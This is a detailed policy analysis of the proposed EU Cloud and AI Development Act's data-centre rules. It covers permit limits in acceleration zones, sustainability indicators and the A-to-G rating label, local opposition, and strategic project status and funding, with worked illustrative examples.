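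Arthur Cox's *EU tech sovereignty package implications* presents the 12-month limit alongside the Commission's EU-wide aim of less than 18 months for all permits by 2030, but the two periods cover different things. The 18-month aim includes access to land, energy permits and network connections, and Title III would not make it binding. The 12-month limit would be binding, but it would apply only in the zones and start only once the application was comprehensive. A project that took eight months to prepare its application and twelve to get a decision would therefore meet the limit, even though the whole process took 20 months.

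### The single information point

Article 12 would entitle developers in a zone to help from a single information point, throughout the project, with every authorisation they need. This office could coordinate planning and building permits, environmental assessments, and permits for taking water, discharging wastewater and reusing heat. It could also help with applications to the electricity network, although the baseline permit excludes the grid connection. Smaller companies would get particular attention and, where appropriate, their own contact channel.

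The office would have no power to grant permits or overrule the authority that grants them. In the option the Commission assessed, the national coordinator would have referred blocked cases upwards for a quick decision. Article 12 omits that task and provides only that the office's role "may include" coordination and monitoring, so a government could set up little more than a helpdesk.

Governments could give the job to the information points that already exist under the Gigabit Infrastructure Act, a 2024 law on building telecoms networks. That would be quick and cheap, and the existing rules on online access and settling disputes would apply. The staff would know about cables and ducts but might never have dealt with a 130 MW substation or a row of diesel generators. The Commission's cost estimate assumes four full-time staff per country each year. That may be enough for Estonia but seems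 too few for Germany, where the office would have to deal with 16 states and their municipalities.

Of the 30 data-centre operators who answered the Commission's consultation, 83% supported a one-stop shop for permits, and 97% supported faster approval and clear conditions for strategic or critical projects.

### A second law for environmental assessments

Article 13(1) depends on a separate law that is still under negotiation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) would set common procedures for the assessments required by five EU directives, which cover individual projects, public plans, habitats, birds and water. Each country would also need a single point of contact for these assessments, according to Chambers' *Commission proposal for a regulation to speed up environmental assessments*. A developer in a zone would then have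 two coordinators, unless the government merged the two offices.

An annex to the environmental proposal contains a "toolbox" of faster procedures for strategic projects. Under Article 13(1), every data centre in an acceleration zone would count as strategic for this purpose, even if the Commission had not selected it as a data centre strategic project under the Cloud and AI Development Act.

The toolbox's three main tools are overriding public interest, tacit approval and dispute settlement. The first concerns projects that would damage protected nature. Under the Habitats Directive, such a project can go ahead only if there is no alternative, it serves an overriding public interest and the country compensates for the damage. The European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025) would make it easier for certain projects to pass the public-interest test. The other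 two conditions would presumably still apply, since the Commission says derogations from the directives are outside the proposal's scope.

Tacit approval, which treats an authority's silence as consent, would apply only within the environmental procedure, so a developer could not get a building permit this way. Article 13 of the Cloud and AI Development Act has no tacit approval rule of its own. The 2023 renewable energy directive allows tacit approval for some intermediate steps but requires an explicit final decision.

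The toolbox may not become law. Emma Wiesner, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the legislation, proposed deleting it and the article that introduces it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. By 19 November 2026 the legislation was in trilogues, the negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, according to BILL's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*. If the negotiators agreed to delete the toolbox, Article 13(1) would refer to rules that didn't exist, and lawmakers would have to write the tools into the Cloud and AI Development Act itself or do without them. The baseline permit and the 12-month limit would remain either way.

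### The dispute over the toolbox

Environmental groups object to the aim and the likely results. ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, wants simplification to address the real bottlenecks instead of lowering the standards that the EU treaties guarantee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, warns that the environmental proposal and related laws could lead to fewer impact assessments, more automatic approvals and less access to the courts, as Euronews (2026) reports.

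*Better, faster, stronger* (2026), by ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, supports deleting the toolbox because the toolbox would create "more permit fragility than certainty". A permit granted because an authority missed its deadline has no written reasons, which makes it easier to challenge in court. A developer that started building under such a permit could lose it halfway through construction. In 2001 the Court of Justice ruled against Belgium over regional laws that treated an authority's silence as a decision on an environmental permit, because the relevant directives required authorities to examine each application.

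Niels Fuglsang, the Danish MEP in charge of the separate directive on energy permits, supports tacit approval in that directive so that administrative delays don't hold up projects. Tacit approval is less risky for a minor intermediate step, such as confirming that a file is complete, than for a decision on whether a project would harm a protected river. Limiting the toolbox to minor steps would address much of the criticism but save less time.

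The groups' concern about access to the courts refers to a rule described in McCann FitzGerald's *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*. Member states could stop opponents from raising arguments in court that they hadn't raised during the permit procedure, but only if the authority had published the necessary information in time. Developers would face fewer late objections, but residents would need expert advice much earlier, often before they knew how serious a project's effects were. The law firm doubts that the proposal's time limits will greatly change overall project schedules.

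The Commission replies that assessments would remain "essential safeguards". It says the proposal complies with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees access to environmental information, public participation and access to justice. A senior official also told members of Parliament that giving every project the same priority would be unrealistic and could put the truly strategic ones at risk. That is a fair reason to prioritise some projects, but it doesn't justify giving priority status to every data centre in a zone regardless of its use, as Article 13(1) would do.

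### What happens if an authority misses the limit

Article 13 provides for no automatic permit, fine or compensation if an authority misses the twelve-month deadline. Under the Gigabit Infrastructure Act, an authority's silence can count as a permit for some telecoms works, but Article 12 applies only that act's rules on information points. A developer could use the dispute procedure that comes with those rules, although a ruling that the authority was late wouldn't necessarily produce a permit.

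National courts offer a stronger remedy. Because the regulation would apply directly, a developer could ask a court to order a decision. The developer might also claim damages, but it would have to prove a serious breach and that the delay had caused its loss, which is difficult if the site had no electricity anyway. The Commission could take the government to the Court of Justice, but that would come too late to help the project.

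Many developers would hesitate to sue an authority whose goodwill they needed for their next permit. An authority close to its deadline could also refuse the application, which would meet the deadline but force the developer to start again.

### How earlier limits have worked

EU law has set similar limits before, but they have worked poorly for renewable energy. A 2018 directive generally gave authorities two years to decide on a renewable power plant, and governments had until mid-2021 to write that into national law. Permits can still take up to nine years in some countries. The directive let authorities add time for environmental procedures and appeals, so a project can take far longer than two years without anyone breaking the rules.

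The industrial laws are newer, and both entered into force in mid-2024. The Critical Raw Materials Act allows 27 months to permit strategic mines and 15 for processing and recycling plants. The Net-Zero Industry Act allows 9 to 18 months for factories, depending on their size and status. The Commission selected the first strategic raw materials projects in March 2025, so even if a developer submitted a complete application for a mine that month, the deadline would not fall until June 2027.

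The Commission wrote in December 2025 that initiatives to shorten permit procedures still faced significant hurdles, in particular a lack of administrative capacity and digitalisation. Three months later it proposed amending the Net-Zero Industry Act as part of a wider law on industrial capacity, according to the accompanying impact assessment. An amendment so soon suggests that the Commission thought more was needed, though it doesn't prove that the limits had failed.

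National limits have similar problems. Romanian law requires authorities to issue a building permit within 30 days, but in practice it takes 6 to 12 months. Since 2024, EU law has also given network operators three months to tell applicants how they are handling a connection request. This gives applicants a faster answer but doesn't add capacity to the grid.

A time limit probably works best where applications are delayed because nobody is working on them, and worst where an office has too few specialists. The zones could reduce the work per project, because officials would have done part of it in advance. But they would first have to produce the baseline permit, probably while handling their usual applications.

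### A timeline for a 100 MW data centre

The table gives dates for the illustrative data centre with 100 MW of IT load in two places: an emerging market where the grid connection takes four years, and an established hub where it takes seven. All the dates depend on the assumption that lawmakers adopt the Act in December 2027, in line with the institutions' plan to finish negotiations by the end of that year. They also depend on the government treating the six-month deadline for zones as binding, despite the conflict with the Act's later date of application, and on the developer requesting a grid connection on the day the government designates the zone.

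| Step | Assumed duration | Emerging market | Established hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | – | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Government designates the zone | 6 months | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| Government issues the baseline permit and the developer applies for the rest | 18 months | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2030 |
| Developer has its remaining permits | 12 months | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2031 |
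| Building is ready | 24 months | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |
| Grid connection is ready | 4 or 7 years from 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2032 | 1 July 2035 |
| Operation begins | – | 1 January 2033 | 1 July 2035 |

In the emerging market, the electricity arrives six months before the building is ready, so the opening date depends on permits and construction. If the remaining permits took 24 months rather than the 12 allowed, the data centre would open a year later. In the hub, the finished building would stand without power for two and a half years, so an extra year of permitting would not delay the opening.

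The first developer in a zone may gain little from the baseline permit. The developer would wait 18 months for the government to put that permit in place, and then 12 months for its own permits. A competitor outside the zone that started at the same time and needed 30 months under the ordinary procedure would get its permits on the same day. Later applicants would benefit more because the baseline permit would already exist. For example, a developer that submitted a comprehensive application in January 2031 could start building in January 2032.

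The result for the emerging market also depends on the grid rules. If the network operator accepted connection requests only from developers with a valid planning application, as EirGrid does in Ireland, the four-year wait for electricity would start on 1 January 2030. The electricity would arrive on 1 January 2034, a year after the building was ready and too late for the Commission's period for tripling capacity. The 12-month limit covers the authorities' procedure but not time in court, so a court challenge that stopped construction for 18 months would push the opening to July 2034.

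## Environmental standards and local consent

Court challenges to data centres often come from people worried about water, noise or emissions. An acceleration zone's environmental rules therefore affect how quickly companies can build there, as well as how much harm they do. The proposal leaves most of those rules to national governments. Article 11(1) specifies how governments would have to measure sustainability in a zone, but it sets no minimum values.

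### The fourteen indicators

The text that the Council of the EU circulated would require a government "setting sustainability requirements" for data centres in a zone to use indicators (a) to (n) from an existing reporting law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines these indicators.

| Subject | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | (a) power demand of the installed computing equipment; (b) total floor area; (c) floor area of the computer rooms |
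| Energy | (d) total energy use; (e) energy use of the computing equipment |
| Help for the grid | (f) whether the site provides services such as shifting its peak demand; (g) average battery capacity offered to the grid |
| Water | (h) total water input; (i) drinking-water input |
| Heat | (j) waste heat reused outside the site; (k) average temperature of the waste heat |
| Cooling | (l) temperature setting for the air entering the computers; (m) types of refrigerant; (n) cooling degree days, which show how hot the local climate is |

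The words "when setting" leave a government free to set no requirements. A government that did set them would also choose the values, so one country could cap PUE at 1.2 and another at 1.8, and both would comply. Common indicators would make that difference easy to see, but they would also help developers find the laxest zone, which would give a government that wants investment a reason to offer it.

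The list leaves out indicators (o) to (r), which cover renewable energy. Article 11(1) doesn't specify whether governments may add their own indicators. If they may not, a government couldn't make a minimum share of renewable electricity one of a zone's sustainability requirements.

Germany could run into this problem. As adopted in 2023, its Energy Efficiency Act requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. They must also reuse at least 10% of their energy, or 20% if they open from July 2028. The fourteen indicators cover both rules, but not the act's requirement that data centres use only renewable electricity from 2027. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dispute over nuclear power held up the EU's sustainability label, and that dispute may explain the omission.

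### Energy, water, heat and renewables as ratios

The 2024 regulation combines the indicators into four ratios, which make sites of different sizes comparable. The table shows these ratios for the illustrative data centre with 100 MW of IT load. At full load, its computing equipment would use 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. The amounts of water, reused heat and renewable energy are assumptions.

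| Ratio | Formula | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | total energy ÷ energy of computing equipment | 1,138.8 GWh ÷ 876 GWh = 1.3 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | water input ÷ energy of computing equipment | 350,400 m³ ÷ 876,000 MWh = 0.4 |
| Energy reuse factor | reused waste heat ÷ total energy | 113.9 GWh ÷ 1,138.8 GWh = 10% |
| Renewable energy factor | renewable energy ÷ total energy | 569.4 GWh ÷ 1,138.8 GWh = 50% |

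A WUE of 0.4 cubic metres per megawatt-hour equals 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. A government could calculate the first three ratios from the fourteen indicators, but it would also need the renewable-energy figures to calculate the fourth.

Cutting the data centre's PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 would save 876 × 0.1 = 87.6 GWh a year, a large saving that better cooling can often achieve. But PUE does not measure how much electricity a site uses in total. A data centre with 200 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.2 would use about 2,100 GWh a year at full load, nearly twice as much as the 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.3.

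PUE also leaves out where the electricity comes from. With the same PUE, the 100 MW data centre would cause about 57,000 tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 683,000 tonnes on a coal-heavy grid that emits 600 grams.

Finally, PUE treats all the energy that reaches the servers as useful, even if they sit idle. Suppose the operator installed new servers that did the same work with 80 MW instead of 100, while the power for cooling and losses fell only from 30 MW to 28. The site would draw 108 MW instead of 130, a cut of 17%, but its PUE would worsen from 1.3 to 1.35 (108 ÷ 80). A government that set only a PUE limit would give operators no credit for that saving.

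Heat reuse depends heavily on location. The Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centres above 1 MW to reuse their waste heat unless the operator can show that this isn't technically or economically feasible. Only 8% of the EU's data centres recover heat, according to Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026), which cites a Commission report of October 2025. The heat is usually too cool for a district heating network, so reusing it means paying for heat pumps and pipes.

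Developers are also planning new sites farther from the homes that could use the heat. European data centres planned for 2026 to 2028 are on average 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for those delivered between 2022 and 2025, according to Reuters data in Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*. Smaller towns may also have heating networks, but these can absorb much less heat. If a government put its zone where land and power were plentiful, most of the heat would often go unused.

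### What operators report and what the public can see

Every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database once a year. Only about 36% of eligible sites had done so in the figures published in 2025. Operators with good figures have more reason to report, so the averages may well make the sector look better than it is.

The average PUE of 1.29 is respectable, though individual sites vary widely. E&E News' *The EU wants to build thousands more data centers* reports that draft Commission documents, which POLITICO obtained before the June package, show that many data centres have poor energy and water efficiency. The International Institute of Refrigeration reports that renewables supply 87% of the energy, but the regulation's definition of renewable energy includes guarantees of origin. These certificates prove that a renewable plant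 produced a certain amount of electricity, and producers can sell them separately from the electricity. A data centre can therefore buy enough certificates to count as fully renewable even when gas plants are supplying its power.

The database contains no figure for greenhouse gas emissions. Operators report their servers' computing performance, but this is compulsory only for new servers, and Article 11(1) also leaves out that indicator.

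Residents near a data centre can't look up its data because the 2024 regulation obliges the Commission and governments to keep data on individual sites confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals and averages. *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses an investigation by Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, into a confidentiality clause. Operators have a fair interest in hiding details that would help competitors, such as how quickly their halls are filling up. It is harder to justify treating a site's yearly water use as a trade secret in a region with regular droughts.

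### The A-to-G label

The Commission adopted a rating scheme for data centres on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. It is unclear whether either objected or asked for more time. If the scheme takes effect, an EU database will issue a label, similar to those on refrigerators, for each data centre that reports to it. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which describes the July draft of the scheme.

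Data centres would get one grade for energy and another for water. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, sets these limits, which the July draft kept:

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUE, up to | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | higher |
| WUE in litres per kWh, up to | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | higher |

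The label would end some of the secrecy by naming the site and its operator. But in the March draft it shows classes and percentages, not total electricity or water use. Residents couldn't work out the totals from the label either, because the top size category covers everything above 10 MW.

Separate grades for energy and water are sensible because operators can often improve one at the expense of the other. Evaporative cooling, for example, consumes water to save electricity. If it lowered the illustrative data centre's PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 and raised its WUE from 0.1 to 0.6, the site would move from C to B for energy and from A to D for water. Each year it would save 88 GWh of electricity and use an extra 438,000 cubic metres of water, about as much as 9,600 people use at home at 125 litres a day each. That could be a good trade in Finland and a very bad one in southern Spain, but the WUE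 scale is the same in both.

The technology industry has a related objection to the scheme. Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, gives CCIA Europe's view that it neglects differences between places. A data centre in a hot climate needs more cooling, and the draft label would show local cooling degree days without adjusting the grade for them. The complaint is fair if the grade is meant to show how well an operator runs its site, but less convincing if planners want to know where a new data centre would use the least electricity.

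Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) makes the more serious criticism that the draft ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment. According to Linklaters, the Commission would have to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider adding indicators for that equipment.

The rules on guarantees of origin became looser between the March and July drafts. In March the Commission wanted certificates to match the data centre's consumption in 15-minute periods and to come from the same electricity price area, where such detailed certificates were available. The plants also had to be no more than ten years old. In July it dropped the time-matching from the basic indicator and accepted certificates from any connected price area, while a separate indicator kept stricter rules for new plants. This may be the weakness that Mereu (2026) criticises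 in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. The July draft also added a measure for nuclear power, so the label would show it alongside renewables.

Data centres still at the design stage could take part voluntarily. That could be useful in an acceleration zone, where a government could ask each developer for a provisional grade before allocating land.

### The wait for minimum standards

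The label would not require operators to improve. The Commission is preparing a separate law on minimum performance standards for data centres, with a public consultation open until 14 December 2026 and a proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

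If lawmakers then needed 19 months, as they did for the first Chips Act, the standards would become law around the end of 2028. Governments could designate their first acceleration zones by mid-2028, so data centres there could get permits under national requirements, or none. It isn't yet known whether the later standards would apply to existing buildings.

In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls meaningful performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and asks for a phased approach based on evidence. The evidence is thin, since most eligible sites are missing from the first published data. But the operators who failed to report are partly responsible for that, and a cautious limit that ruled out only the worst designs would need less data than an ambitious one.

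Binding commitments from another source also look unlikely soon. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft on 26 November.

### Would faster building raise emissions and water stress?

Environmental and digital-rights groups criticise the expansion of data centres. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders' briefing*, written for charitable foundations, says that data centres' electricity demand cancels out gains from renewable energy and prolongs reliance on fossil fuels. It also says that they divert water for cooling and are often located in the poorest neighbourhoods. In The Brussels Times' *'More and more data centres in Belgium' under latest EU plans*, Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights criticises the Commission for assuming in June that Europe would "magically" become competitive if it just kept adding data centres.

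Part of the industry has strengthened the groups' case on emissions. *Europe must choose between AI and climate goals, data center lobby says* (Giordano, 2026) reports that the technology sector argued in June 2026 that only gas plants are reliable enough today to power the EU's AI goals. If developers in the zones act on that view, faster permits will bring forward gas use as well as computing.

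Water is a more local problem. In December 2024 Amazon asked the regional government of Aragon, in Spain, to let its three data centres there use 48% more water. A national average can't show whether a river basin has water to spare, so a government would need to set a zone's water limit by what the area can supply. Article 11(1) would allow governments to do this but not require it.

Supporters of expansion reply that Europe can add clean power along with the data centres. Stan reports that Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, has said companies must support clean power and recycle their waste heat. New data centres can also replace less efficient server rooms in offices, and computing that Europe turns away might move to countries with dirtier electricity.

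The best climate argument for expanding data centres rests on the EU's emissions trading system. Power stations must hand in an allowance for every tonne of CO₂ they emit, and the EU caps the number of allowances. If the cap holds, extra demand from data centres makes allowances more expensive and forces cuts elsewhere, so total emissions need not rise. However, other electricity users would bear part of the cost, and higher prices could lead governments to loosen the cap.

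Better efficiency alone can't offset growth on this scale. If capacity tripled, data centres would use about 293 terawatt-hours of electricity a year even if the average PUE fell from 1.29 to 1.2 across old and new sites. They use 105 now and would use 315 with triple the capacity at today's efficiency. Whether emissions rise therefore depends mostly on the limit on allowances and on how much clean generation companies add, neither of which the zone rules would guarantee.

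### Local opposition and its results

Meta planned to build the Netherlands' largest data centre on farmland in the town of Zeewolde. The municipal council was fully involved in the decision and approved the plan in December 2021, but three months later a local party that opposed the project won the municipal election. Meta paused its plans the same month and then abandoned them. The Dutch government later restricted new hyperscale data centres in most of the country.

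In Athenry, by contrast, many residents marched in support of Apple's data centre project and only a few objectors appealed. Apple gave up the project in 2018, and a generous offer to the town would probably not have changed that.

Local authorities sometimes refuse projects. In August 2024, South Dublin County Council rejected a Google data centre, citing insufficient grid capacity and a lack of on-site renewable energy. Around Milan, developers are making their own agreements with small towns, and a town with only a handful of planners is in a weak position to negotiate with a multinational company. Matteo Piloni, a regional councillor, says companies will invest €10 billion in data centres in the Milan area in 2025 and 2026 without any estimates of the energy, water and land the centres will use, according to Osservatorio Balcani Caucaso Transeuropa's *Data Centers, AI, and the Climate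 Panic Button*.

Opponents now work together across borders. In early November 2026, thousands marched in Dublin to demand a moratorium on new large data centres, and thousands more joined protests in cities including Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza, according to Wade, who supports the campaign. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers* gives European communities practical steps to take when a developer arrives. The protests have not changed the proposal so far, but a national moratorium would stop construction in the zones even if permits there were granted quickly.

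### A voice, a share and commitments that bind

In a November article in AI Policy Bulletin (2026), Salvatore d'Ambrosio argues that Europe needs the support of towns to build its own computing capacity. He asks Parliament and the Council to amend the proposal to give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and enforceable commitments. He points to the United States, where residents' opposition stopped or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion in total, between January and March 2026.

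The American figure counts delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and some of these projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers. It also can't show that sharing the benefits would have won over opponents. But it is evidence that local consent is a practical problem for anyone who wants to triple capacity, including people who care little about the environmental arguments.

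The proposal would give towns some of the say d'Ambrosio wants. Under Article 10(4), governments would have to involve local authorities when designating a zone. But a council's agreement is different from residents' consent, as Zeewolde shows. Residents could comment during the environmental assessment of the whole zone, but only before they knew which companies were coming or what they would build. Once the government had issued the baseline permit, fewer decisions would remain open.

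For individual projects, under Article 12(2)(e), the single information point's role may include informing the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance". This task is optional. An office trying to increase acceptance would have little incentive to publish an unflattering forecast of water use, and residents would have little reason to trust the office. Lawmakers could easily improve the article by requiring the office to publish each project's expected electricity use, water use and generator running hours, and later the actual figures.

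The articles on zones contain no duty to share benefits. A data centre creates many construction jobs but few permanent ones, so a town may get little in return for the land and the noise. Developers can offer heat or money. In Tallaght, a suburb of Dublin, an Amazon data centre supplies free waste heat to a local heating network. German law allows wind-farm operators to pay nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generate. If the illustrative data centre paid the same rate on the electricity it uses, nearby municipalities would receive about €2.3 million a year at full load, which is a large sum for a small town but only a small part of the site's electricity bill.

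Britain may go further than the EU. Its government is considering making data centres invest in local communities as part of an AI "covenant", according to *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* (Collins, 2026).

The proposal offers towns least on enforcement. A developer could promise jobs, heat and careful water use to win support for a project, and the articles on zones would give the town no way to enforce these promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fair AI-Fueled Data Center Development for Communities* (2026) says agreements between developers and communities need specific numerical targets, secured funding, independent monitoring and meaningful enforcement. A promise to deliver 100 GWh of heat a year from the third year of operation, with a deposit that the town keeps if the developer falls short, would meet that standard, but a promise to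 "explore heat reuse" would not.

Governments could add such terms without waiting for an amendment, for example in leases of public land. Developers would object that every extra negotiation takes time. The government and the towns could avoid most of that delay by agreeing on standard terms for a whole zone before any company applied, which would also spare each small town from bargaining alone.

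## Strategic project status and who would pay for the buildout

Under Article 14, the Commission could designate individual data centre projects as strategic anywhere in the EU, inside or outside the acceleration zones that governments would choose. Developers would probably apply in the hope of public money, but the proposal offers little of it, and private companies would have to pay for most of the new capacity.

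### How a developer would apply

A developer could apply only when the Commission opened a call for expressions of interest. Article 14 sets no date for the first call and no deadline for a decision, so developers would find it hard to plan a project's financing around designation. If the article applied from January 2029 and the Commission took a year to run a call, the first designations would come in early 2030.

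The application would have to show that the project met at least two of five criteria:

- it directly supports essential public functions, such as research, education, healthcare or public safety
- it has highly sustainable or innovative features
- it helps to keep the electricity grid stable and meets needs that the grid operator has evaluated, for example with large clean power plants and storage on site
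- it supports the use of chips, servers or quantum computers designed or manufactured in the EU
- it addresses a major shortage of computing in an area that the Commission has identified under Article 15, and contributes significantly to the local economy.

Meeting two criteria wouldn't guarantee a project strategic status, because under Article 14 the Commission "may" designate it but doesn't have to. A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul a refusal, though judges usually give the Commission wide discretion in technical assessments.

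The status would last for the project's predicted lifetime, which the developer would also have to substantiate. A data centre's building can stand for decades, but operators often replace the servers after about five years, so a developer that qualified with European chips could later switch to imported ones. The Commission could then withdraw the status, as it could if incorrect information in the application had affected compliance. But Article 14 doesn't require developers to report regularly, so the Commission might never find out.

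### Two invented applications

Two illustrative projects each have 100 MW of IT load. One developer plans to build in a region with few data centres. It has contracts to run computing for the region's hospitals and university, and would put a solar farm and a large battery beside the site. The grid operator has confirmed in writing that the battery would help stabilise the local grid.

The other developer plans to build near Frankfurt and has leased the whole site to a large American cloud provider. It expects a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.12, meaning the site would use 12% more energy than its computing equipment alone. It has also signed a contract to buy electricity from a wind farm on the coast.

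| Criterion | Regional project | Frankfurt project |
|---|---|---|
| Public functions | Met, with signed contracts | Not met; the tenant may serve hospitals, but the developer can't show it |
| Sustainable or innovative features | Doubtful, with ordinary cooling and a PUE of 1.3 | Probably met, with a very low PUE |
| Help for the grid | Met, with the operator's written evaluation | Not met; the PPA does nothing for the local grid |
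| European hardware | Not met | Not met |
| Shortage area | Not yet met | Not met |
| Result | Two criteria, so eligible | One criterion, so not eligible |

The regional project could meet the shortage criterion only after the Commission identified the region as short of capacity, and Article 15 sets no deadline for that. A developer that applied before then would have to meet two other criteria.

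The Frankfurt developer might be able to save its application cheaply, because Article 14 sets no minimum amount of European hardware. A few racks of servers assembled in the EU might be enough. The article also doesn't define "highly sustainable" or mention the rating scheme that the European Commission intends to use to assess it. The Commission could fix both problems in the text of each call, for instance by requiring class A for energy and a minimum share of European servers.

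### What the status would bring

A project that lost its designation would lose "all rights connected to that status under this Regulation", but Article 14 doesn't list any. The 12-month permit limit and the baseline permit would apply only in acceleration zones, where a data centre project would get both even without the designation, along with a separate strategic status under environmental law. A strategic project outside a zone would get neither permit benefit. By contrast, the Critical Raw Materials Act ties its permit deadlines to strategic project status.

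Two recitals describe the expected benefits. Recital 42 mentions proportionate support from national governments, and Recital 43 says EU programmes and funds should also support these projects. But recitals aren't binding, and Recital 43 makes the EU support subject to each fund's own rules and does not determine the EU's next long-term budget.

The European Commission's impact assessment describes the measure on EU funding as purely declarative and uses a fictitious amount to model its effects. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) still includes the measure in the preferred package and reports that data-centre operators and cloud providers support it, though they may have expected more than a declaration.

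An obvious amendment would be to list the benefits of strategic project status, but it is unclear whether anyone in Parliament has tabled one. Lawmakers could give the status some value without spending EU money by extending the 12-month permitting limit to every data centre strategic project. Permitting offices would find that limit harder to meet outside a zone because no baseline permit would exist there.

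Connect Europe wants Article 14 to also cover edge nodes and the renovation of existing data centres. Renovation could add capacity quickly because these sites already have grid connections.

### National aid and the competitiveness seal

EU law generally forbids governments from favouring particular companies with public money if this distorts competition and affects trade between member states. A government that wants an exception normally has to notify the Commission and wait for its approval. Recital 42 leaves these rules in place, so the Commission could select a data centre as a strategic project and later refuse to let a government subsidise it.

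Before the proposal, the European Commission (2025) had already mentioned in its call for evidence possible support for particularly innovative and sustainable data centres, within the state aid rules. Under Recital 42 of the proposal, data centre strategic projects should address a market failure without crowding out private finance.

Suppose the regional project would cost €1.6 billion to build, and its expected lifetime profits were worth €1.5 billion today. No private investor would build it, but a grant of €100 million would close the gap. If the Frankfurt project cost the same and its lease were worth €1.9 billion, a grant would only make a profitable project more profitable. But the developer supplies the forecast and has a strong incentive to understate profits. A government could protect itself by requiring repayment if profits exceeded the forecast.

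National aid could also worsen the concentration of data centres in a few countries. When the EU relaxed its state aid rules during the energy crisis of 2022, Germany and France accounted for about three-quarters of the aid the Commission approved. Both already have large hubs, and a poorer country with too few data centres would struggle to match their subsidies.

Small companies seem keener on financial help than large ones. In the Commission's consultation, 76% of small and medium-sized companies supported tax incentives for sustainable technologies, compared with 39% of large companies. Large companies were more interested in faster approval for strategic projects, which 81% of them supported. Only 17 smaller companies and 49 large ones answered, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern makes sense because a hyperscaler can finance a data centre itself and mainly wants to start building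 sooner.

The competitiveness seal would be a quality label under the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for 2028 to 2034. Data centre strategic projects would receive it if they also met the fund's conditions. The EU already awards a similar label, the STEP Seal, to projects in strategic technologies to show other public funds and private investors that they have passed an EU quality check. Such a label provides no funding by itself. It could help a little-known regional operator get a meeting with a bank, but the bank would still want to see a grid connection and paying customers.

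Lawmakers also have to adopt the fund before anyone can award the seal. The fund's size depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which needs unanimous agreement from national governments and the European Parliament's consent. EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether they will get one. The timing matters because the EU's current spending programmes end in 2027, probably before Article 14 would apply.

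### The cost of tripling capacity and the money in sight

Implement Consulting Group estimates that Europe needs to invest €400 billion in data-centre capacity by 2030. Tripling the EU's 12.4 GW would add almost 25 GW. If the estimate covers roughly that increase, each megawatt would cost about €16 million, and the illustrative data centre with 100 MW of IT load would cost about €1.6 billion.

Costs vary widely around this average. According to the European Commission, AI computing infrastructure can cost 10 to 30 times as much as a general-purpose data centre. The total cost therefore depends heavily on how much of the new capacity is for AI. Operators also have to pay part of that cost again whenever they replace the chips.

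In an answer to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) cited a much smaller figure from the Draghi report, an infrastructure investment gap of around €75 billion until 2030. The gap is presumably the amount still missing after expected investment, so both estimates can be right.

| | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment needed, according to Implement Consulting Group | €400 billion | 2026–2030 | €80 billion |
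| Investment gap, cited by the European Commission | €75 billion | 2026–2030 | €15 billion |
| Digital part of the proposed European Competitiveness Fund | €51.5 billion | 2028–2034 | €7.4 billion |

The yearly averages in the first two rows assume that the spending is spread over five years. Spending the fund's whole digital budget on data centres would cover only 9% of the estimated yearly need, and data centres would have to compete with other digital technologies for that money. This comparison does not cover funding for AI gigafactories.

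The Act itself would mostly pay for staff. The European Commission plans to assign 25 full-time employees, including 15 moved from other work. They would have to implement the whole Act, including the rules on cloud sovereignty and joint purchasing, so only a few could assess applications under Article 14. The Commission estimates that national authorities would spend €106 million to €236 million over ten years under the policy option closest to the zones. That would cover officials and the work of administering support schemes, but not the support itself.

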